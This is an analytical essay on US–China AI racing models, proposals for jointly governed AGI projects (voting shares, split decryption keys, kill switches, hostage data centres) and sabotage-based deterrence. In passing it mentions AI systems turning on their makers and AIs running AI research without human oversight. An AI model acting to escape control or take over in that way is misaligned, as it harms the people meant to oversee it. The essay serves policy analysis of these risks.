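If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. For two equal states (Δ = 0) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

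If C is 5, winning by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 on average, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × 0.10, or about 0.08. Pausing together is worth 0.50. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Cost of losing control, C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Forced race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust problem |
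| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Joint pause |

The appendix to the paper gives the exact boundaries. If L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it will pause alongside a rival that pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L/0.15 − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)L/0.15 − 1.

For the two equal states, these values are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does. Between the two values, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does.

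Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, where only the laggard races. With a gap of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

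Cooperation becomes easier when winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Greater danger makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a unilateral pause harder, because the formula uses the same number for the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. If the risk doubles to 30%, a joint pause becomes possible at a C of 0.58, but a state will pause against a racing rival only if C is above 21.

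Whether the model favours restraint depends on how much worse a government considers catastrophe than defeat. In a winner-takes-all contest, defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. For that government, C is 0, and it would be in a forced race. It would have little interest in this kind of pause, which gives it a 50% chance of defeat. It might accept a permanent ban on building superintelligence, but the model does not include that option.

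### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Real competitors can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of that kind between two profit-maximising firms. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The paper appeared that September, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down.

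At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance its AI. A safety threshold, the level of AI that existing safety methods can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster might strike and end their profits for good. In the general model, the hazard can grow as the leader moves further beyond the threshold. A firm's profits rise at rate α as its own AI improves and fall at rate β as its rival's improves. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, the same speed as the threshold.

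Suppose the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the threshold, firms discount future profits at a rate of *r* = 0.10, α − β is 0.06 and *g* is 0.5. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.3 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.06 but may end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.06) times its current yearly profit. The two values are equal when λ is 0.03. When λ is 0.05, racing firms are worth only 11.1 times their current yearly profit, so both would be better off if both paced.

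This comparison shows what the firms would choose together, which is not yet the full equilibrium condition, because each firm must also want to stick to its choice given what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.04, they are:

- Below a hazard of 0.03, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- From 0.03 to 0.05, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
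- Above 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Pacing becomes stable at (1 − *g*)(α − β), the point where it starts to benefit both firms. Each firm can see the other speed up and match it at once, so breaking away starts a race without gaining a lead. Racing can persist up to (1 − *g*)α because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that drops from full speed to *g* while its rival never slows gives up 0.05 of growth. When both slow down, each gets back 0.02 because its rival is no longer pulling ahead. Between the two limits, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to end.

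Delay can also make restraint unattractive. If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they must stop and wait for safety to catch up. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.04, waiting is better than racing only if it takes less than about two years. At a hazard of 0.10, the wait can be up to about seven years. Firms so far above the threshold that they would have to wait longer would rather keep racing and accept the risk.

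Patience usually helps in this model, because a patient firm cares more about the greater hazards it would meet later in a race. In the earlier example of a state seizing a shared system, patience had the opposite effect and made seizing it more attractive. The difference is that a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns more than its rival but can never shut it out, so the model does not cover cases where someone can gain a decisive advantage.

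*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which the outcome depends heavily on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. Neither firm is sure that the other is, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. An endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could cooperate simply by showing each other that they are rational, but that may be hard for governments that regard each other as reckless.

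### Does holding back make anyone safer?

In Tan's "suicide region", each state rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it assumes that its rival will deploy anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race whatever it does. They argue instead that no government can be certain of this, and that a government's own restraint makes the other side less likely to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many frontier models were free to download. A government that mistakenly believes its rival is racing may start a race by responding.

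Restraint does little good if the rival ignores it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two equal states and σ at 0.1, a state that pauses while the other races lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12% but cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, the danger depends only on the leader, so a laggard that slows down does not reduce it. A leader that slows down does reduce the danger, but only until its rival catches up. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. Almost all the benefit of restraint comes from the other side's response. Pessimists and optimists can therefore agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether Beijing would slow down if Washington did.

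They also disagree about whether leaders take the danger seriously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a later one. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone must become less secure by that measure, since the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both. A government that thought about security this way would race no matter how great the danger.

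Roussel and colleagues argue that opinion is moving in favour of restraint. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, the declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that governments then founded. These are evidence that people are worried, but they reveal little about C, which depends on whether leaders think losing control would be much worse than losing to a rival. A government can fund a safety institute and still fear China more than it fears losing control. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that politicians facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of their country's long-term interest.

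Even leaders who fear a catastrophe need to think their rivals fear it too. If one side believes the other dismisses the danger, it will expect the other to race, and the trust problem returns.

### Once the system is built and shared

These arguments concern a race to build something dangerous. If a shared system already exists and its owners have made it reasonably safe, fear of an accident does less to deter anyone from seizing it, and the reward for seizing it grows.

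In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation was worth 3 and seizing the system from a partner that cooperated was worth 5. Suppose a state that seized the system and ran it without its partners' checks might lose control of it, an outcome worth −10. If the chance of losing control is 20%, seizing the system is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, and the partners are in a trust dilemma. If safety research cuts the chance to 5%, seizing it is worth 4.25, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar worry that evidence against an AI takeover might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

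Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the danger would still discourage a state from seizing the system and pushing it past the safety threshold, since that state would be exposed to disaster along with everyone else. But the hazard depends on how advanced the leading AI is, not on who controls it, so it would not change if a state seized the system and ran it at the same level as before. With β at 0.04, setting its partner back by the equivalent of ten years' development at full speed would immediately raise the state's profits by about 49%.

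Roussel and colleagues' pause makes an accident less likely but postpones the same problem. The pause ends when one state wins safely, and it does not require the winner to share. In a winner-takes-all contest, the other state then gets nothing.

The other partners' fears also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that must decide whether to attack first. The rival fears how the state will use its power, and only the state knows whether it intends to violate the rival's sovereignty. To reassure the rival, the state would have to show that it will restrain itself even after it gains the advantage. Showing that its AI is safe would not address this fear.

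Inspection is also likely to become harder. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian technology and when a country does not use the technology throughout its economy and armed forces. A project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions, but Katzke and Futerman say that it would stay separate from the economy only "so long as it is not developed". Inspectors looking for a forbidden project can search for a huge data centre. But if hospitals, factories and armies already used a shared system, inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary use from preparations to seize it, and could hardly do so without seeing military secrets.

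An agreement to hold back can still protect a shared system by limiting how powerful it becomes. If the partners keep it well below the level that would give anyone a decisive advantage, there is much less to gain by seizing it. But in *AI 2040*, the United States and China raise their limit over time. This weakens the protection, so they must rely more on how they have divided and guarded the system.

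## The case that a shared system can be made hard to seize

Designers of shared systems try to ensure that a state would gain little from taking sole control. In Powell's model, this means raising the share of the stakes that a seizure would destroy. If the partners could destroy 40% of the system's value, instead of 5%, as they were pushed out, the expected shift in power needed to justify a seizure would rise from about 5 to about 67 percentage points.

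### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", a plan written for Forethought, would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could become ordinary members by buying equity and accepting the rules.

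Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Countries that didn't join but did no frontier training would still get some equity, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with non-members that did frontier training.

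The United States would have less reason to seize this system because it would already control most of it. It would host half the compute and hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone because they need only a simple majority. By seizing the system, it would gain the other members' share of the profits and sole control over major decisions. Forethought accepts this imbalance because it thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance without partners.

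Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought describes this requirement as a meaningful constraint on American power.

Two other safeguards are expressly meant to stop the United States from defecting. Every founder's leaders would have access to the kill switches, and the encrypted weights would be divided among the founders. The plan's strict information security is meant instead to stop outsiders from stealing the weights.

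Half the data centres would be in the United States because that makes the plan more attractive to Washington, and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The other half would be in other founding countries, beyond the reach of American police. American officials similarly proposed balancing atomic plants among nations in 1946.

### Who can pass, block and decrypt

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that did no frontier training of their own, would receive 10%, and later buyers could purchase the remaining 23%. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally and that all the equity carries votes. It has two columns for major decisions because MacAskill's main proposal and its attached draft treaty differ. The treaty requires two-thirds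 of the votes but does not count founders separately.

| Who agrees | Votes | Founders | Passes under main proposal | Passes under draft treaty | Can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | 1 | No | No | No |
| US and its four Five Eyes partners | 59.5% | 5 | No | No | No |
| US and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
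| US and all later buyers | 75% | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| US, five other founders and all later buyers | 84.4% | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | No | No | Yes |

The nine founders can pass a major decision without outside votes only if they all agree, and then by a margin of a third of a percentage point. The United States can block any major decision by itself. The later buyers and the countries in good standing together have 33% of the votes, so they need at least one founder's help to block anything. Under the main proposal, any four founders can also block a decision, however few votes they have, because the remaining five are one short of two-thirds of the founders. Under the draft treaty, the other eight founders could all vote against the United States and still lose if the later buyers sided with it.

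The treaty's rule could be weaker still, because companies may buy equity but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, leaving countries with 77%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty. The same would be true before anyone bought the 23%, if unsold shares did not count. Forethought does not specify how to count them. The requirement that six founders agree would prevent the United States from deciding alone, so that requirement matters more than any particular division of the shares.

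Decrypting the weights also takes six of the nine founders. The Five Eyes countries are one short, and the four chip-supplying countries can block decryption by refusing together. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the United States, so America's partners could decrypt the model without American consent and run it on their half of the compute, even though the rules would require American votes to release it.

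Forethought suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The project would probably encrypt the weights and divide only the key, which is a number. Suppose the key is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. The designer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two people can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7, but one person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

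### If the host defects anyway

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips need decrypted weights to answer a question or continue training, so once six founders have agreed to deploy a model, it may sit decrypted in an American data centre for months. The host state could then try to extract it. Special hardware can keep data encrypted outside the processor and let a distant partner check which software is running, but it has to withstand a government with physical access and unlimited time. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

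The split would still stop members from casually taking copies home. The original Intelsat gave its members all its technical information, but an AGI project could share less and give members only encrypted pieces of the weights, as someone pointed out in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier Forethought paper.

The host would also keep legal authority over the staff. Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and all three are subject to American law. The treaty would make the project the owner of the models, but American courts and police would decide whether to enforce that ownership inside the United States.

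Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If it could, New Zealand could threaten to shut down the whole project over a trade dispute. And if each of the eight smaller founders had a 2% chance each year of shutting the system down by mistake or in anger, there would be about a 15% chance each year that at least one would do so.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to avoid giving any one country this power. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With eight countries and six messages required, any three countries could halt the system by withholding their messages. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of an accidental shutdown would fall to about 0.04% per year. Cutting the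 cables would not help the host, because the data centres would stop running without the messages, but the host might be able to alter the equipment that checks them.

The minimum number of messages needed to keep the system running is hard to set. Bostrom's example lets any two-thirds of the countries halt the data centres. With eight countries, that means six. The system would then run on three messages, so a host that had seized it would need to bribe or frighten only three partners into sending theirs. A higher minimum makes the host's task harder, but it also makes it easier for a few partners to demand concessions by threatening to withhold their messages.

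Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. It offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would prevent a small partner such as New Zealand from destroying the whole project. But if the United States owned half the chips, it would still have half the system after all its partners had destroyed theirs.

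A kill switch can deter a seizure even if it might fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, sharing was worth 3 to a state and seizing the system was worth 5. If the host state gets nothing when the switch works, a switch with more than a 40% chance of working is enough to deter it. If the host could then retrain a similar model worth 2 to it, the switch would need a better than 67% chance of working. If the replacement were worth 3 or more, no kill switch would deter the host.

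The United States is well placed to build a replacement. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Its engineers would know how the original was made, and a training run that used all the project's chips would take roughly twice as long on the American half. Forethought's limit on outside training would forbid this, but a state that has just seized the project is unlikely to comply. The chip-supplying countries could refuse to sell the United States more chips, which would have the most effect if the replacement took years to build.

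The partners must also be willing to use the switch. After seizing the system, the United States could offer to keep serving them at a good price. They would then lose that access if they destroyed the system, and might gain nothing, so the threat is hardest to believe when they need it. They could make the threat more credible by having the data centres shut down automatically when inspectors are expelled, though this would lead to more accidents.

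The partners would also have to renegotiate eventually, because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement that permanent terms must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the United States might need its partners' chips and researchers much less than when it signed. This is the commitment problem again, because the partners would be negotiating the lasting division of control when they may have lost the bargaining power they had at signing.

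### Plan A: two systems under mutual watch

In *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the United States and China have no shared model for either to seize, but one of them could still expel the inspectors and use its data centres to race. The plan is meant to ensure that a defector would start the race with no secret knowledge, few hidden chips and little more compute than it had before the deal.

Astral Codex Ten describes a plan in which the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace the existing ones, and finally move nearly all of them into the jointly audited whitesites. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

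Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, described the other protections in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries would then catch up with the leaders, so a state that defected would have few discoveries its rival lacked.

Delay is also dangerous because the world keeps building data centres. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both sides might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built under the agreement to be destroyed if the agreement fails, which would return both sides to roughly where they started.

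Friedman writes that the AI 2040 plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each superpower could easily destroy the other's. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that its purpose is to stop a defector from seizing a decisive advantage in compute.

Plan A also tries to keep the balance of power steady. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25% a year and reach about nine times its starting value after ten years. The scenario therefore rations compute to limit each country's growth to one doubling a year. If the limit worked, it would weaken the declining state's reason to fight in Fearon's and Powell's models, although the two countries could still diverge in other ways, such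 as military spending.

### Who keeps the lead?

Friedman argues that inspection cannot settle the most important question between Washington and Beijing, which is who stays ahead. Each government could be certain that the other was obeying the rules and still find the rules unacceptable. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up. China might like those terms, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

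The plan would guard against seizure by letting nobody keep the lead. Astral Codex Ten explains that China would join because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo thinks the United States would accept the tie because, under current conditions, powerful AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers. Even an obedient superintelligence could help a president or company end American democracy.

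Whether that answer persuades the United States depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it expects a 70% chance of winning if nobody loses control of the AI, a tie gives each side half the prize, and losing control is no worse than losing the race. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, so the tie is worth 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43 of the prize. The United States should prefer the tie only if it thinks the race carries more than a 39% risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's estimate is well above that, but a president who put the risk at 10% would race. China, with a 30% chance of winning, would accept the tie even if it thought the race carried no risk.

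China may not believe it is losing, however. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A confident China might see no need for such an invasive agreement. One of the scenario's authors concedes in reply that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but argues that it would strengthen America's, because the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. By that logic, both sides would want the agreement only if each thought it was behind, and neither would want it if each thought it was ahead.

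The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. The author replies that the AI Futures Project debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks openness and vulnerable data centres would be an improvement even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. Muddling through may be enough for arguments over a particular training method, but it is a poor way to decide how fast both sides may raise the capability limit, because that pace determines how dangerous a defection would be.

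The hostage data centres may create new dangers. Friedman compares them unfavourably with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. A government that expected to lose its data centres in a crisis might attack first, and Canada and Mongolia might object to what happened on their soil. The critique on LessWrong adds that a country could trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying both sides' compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no equally clear sign shows that an AI has become too dangerous, so the victim might not believe the official reason for the attack.

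Plan A does not expect the agreement to last forever. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which began to fall apart after barely two years. Better chips and algorithms might also make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a few hidden computers, and inspection would then no longer help. The planners therefore want to use the delay to make AI safe within a decade or two. According to Friedman, their own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners see a 5–20% chance of anything like Plan A happening at all.

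One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested restricting research to vetted scientists and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that once those scientists found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and could use it in secret. Each would then have to hold back without knowing whether the other was doing the same. Publishing the discovery would not solve this problem and would give the method to everyone else.

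### Giving investors a reason to resist

Bostrom would protect an AGI project with property rights instead of a new treaty organisation. In one version of his model, a single American company builds AGI and sells shares around the world, including to rival governments, but no country can hold more than perhaps 20%. Shares could carry different numbers of votes, and those with the most votes might go only to buyers from countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The model also works with several competing companies, which is closer to today's industry.

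Bostrom expects the United States to be tempted to expropriate such a company, or take it from its shareholders. American defence firms protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would be a more attractive target because it might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. Its owners could also lose control while keeping their shares. The government can already force companies to give its orders priority, and it can restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information.

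He proposes several defences. The company could keep data centres and intellectual property, including model weights, abroad so that the American government could not take everything at once. The United States could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Wealthy and well-connected people in many countries, including the United States, would own shares and oppose any seizure that threatened their investment. Oil and mining companies do something similar when they bring prominent local families into a project in a country with weak courts.

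To see how the first defence works, suppose a company is worth 100 and foreigners own 60% of it. If the United States expropriates them but loses foreign assets worth 30, it ends up with 70 instead of the 40 that Americans owned before. If it loses assets worth 60 or more, it gains nothing. Ignoring taxes and retaliation, expropriation is profitable only if foreigners own a larger share of the company than the seizure would destroy. Wide foreign ownership creates more opponents of a seizure, but it also increases the reward. Moving the weights abroad helps only if no usable copy stays in the United States, but American data centres need a copy to run the model.

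Bostrom's defences work best against a government that wants money. A government seeking a decisive military advantage, or afraid that China is about to get one, would care less about angry shareholders. Bostrom acknowledges that China might continue its own project even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, because Washington could still restrict what the company sold abroad. He thinks shared ownership would make rivals somewhat less desperate, but not enough at present for them to give up their own projects.

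Bostrom argues that his model would be faster to set up than Intelsat for AGI and would rely on laws that courts already enforce. Private shareholders might also resist an American seizure more effectively than foreign governments could. But the country where a company is based collects most of the tax on its profits, so other countries might get more money from Intelsat for AGI. They might also rather deal with an official partnership of governments than with a foreign company. Bostrom intends the model for the period before superintelligence and leaves open what should replace it.

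### Leaving the two leaders out

Countries can also prevent the United States or China from seizing a shared system by building it without either of them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University's Martin School, proposes this for "bridge powers", countries that have skilled researchers and some compute but cannot keep up with frontier AI alone. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, withhold its best models or cut them off. If they avoid foreign models, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

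A partnership would pool compute, data and researchers in a few central facilities, with other work spread among its members. Abecassis and colleagues want it to avoid foreign-owned computers and computers outside its territory. It might rent some at first, but the provider could steal data, tamper with the models or end the service in a crisis. They note that better hardware security could eventually make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. The same advance would make Forethought's encrypted weights safer in American data centres.

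This prevents the most powerful country that might seize the system from hosting it, although each central facility would still be under some member's law. If Germany hosted the largest data centre, for example, it could lock out France. But Germany would have less to gain from doing so than the United States would from seizing the Intelsat project, because Germany would still face two stronger AI powers and would lose the partners whose money and chips had made the system competitive. The blueprint also assumes, for illustration, that members would license the finished models. If members instead received the weights and ran them at home, they would still have working copies if a host seized the central facility.

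The blueprint has no voting shares, split keys or kill switches. It leaves many of those choices to the founding members and calls for an organisation that can decide quickly, with governments supervising independent managers. Speed may conflict with protection against seizure here, as it does in MacAskill's plan, because every extra government whose consent the managers need can also delay them.

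It is less certain whether the partnership could build anything worth seizing. In October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China about 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together about 79,000. The European Union plans five large facilities with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers to run it will cost over $20 billion. They think several countries could afford this together, and that clever research could partly make up for lower spending. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them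 to leave.

The partnership would also depend on American companies for most of its advanced chips. The United States could not take over the partnership's data centres by legal order, but it could block sales of the chips needed for the next generation of models. The partnership's existing system would still work, but it would gradually fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that ending this dependence would require a separate investment in making chips.

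## The case for deterrence or a single leader

The safeguards in Forethought's plan and in Plan A work only if governments agree to them beforehand. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage will restrain the great powers even without an agreement, because a government that fears a rival's AI project can spy on it, interfere with it or bomb it. Others want one country, or a group of allies, to get so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

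### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence for itself alone. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, and that governments should work to keep it stable.

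They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs does AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at about 100 times human speed. Even if all this made progress only ten times faster, a year would bring a decade of development. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. At ten times the speed, that gap would amount to five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

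The doctrine has four steps, and each depends on a condition.

| Step | What a state does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches rival projects through spies and, later, inspectors | It can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work in time to respond |
| Threaten | Makes known what kind of project it would sabotage | The rival believes the threat, and also believes that holding back will keep it safe |
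| Act | Disables the project, starting with mild measures | The project is still vulnerable, and the damage causes more than a short delay |
| Avoid escalation | Keeps the attack limited and leaves room to negotiate | The rival would rather slow down than retaliate |

The possible measures escalate from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They want states to build data centres far from cities and to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war.

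For deterrence to work, the data centres must also remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They propose that states agree not to bury data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

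In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a personal probability. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%. Even if the first were certain, it would rise only to 36%.

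### Where the sequence could fail

A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion is a clear enough red line and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. That example only partly fits, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a foreign government might not notice AIs taking over more of the research inside a rival's laboratory.

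Inspectors could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, objects that this is circular, because without inspectors a state would not know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to get them admitted.

Without inspectors, states would depend on spies, who can count data centres more easily than they can detect new ideas. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company use much less infrastructure than American companies did. A government could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake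 a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for dominance.

The essay warns that a government afraid of missing a real bid for dominance may attack on weak evidence. Suppose it regards domination by a rival as being as bad as war, and expects sabotage to succeed every time but to carry a 10% risk of war. It should then attack whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival is making a bid. If it attacked when it put that chance at 15%, and its estimates were accurate, 85 of every 100 such attacks would hit a project that was not making a bid.

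Sabotage also has to come in time. *Refining MAIM* notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years. Delaney thinks the doctrine only works if the recursion is neither very fast nor very slow, because China could miss a very fast one, and a very slow one might never give the United States a big enough lead to justify an attack.

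Dispersed computing would make the attack harder. Frontier training currently requires very large data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider easy to find and hard to protect. If developers learned to train across many smaller sites, an attacker would have to disable most of them. MIRI cites the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that *Refining MAIM* describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but didn't stop it.

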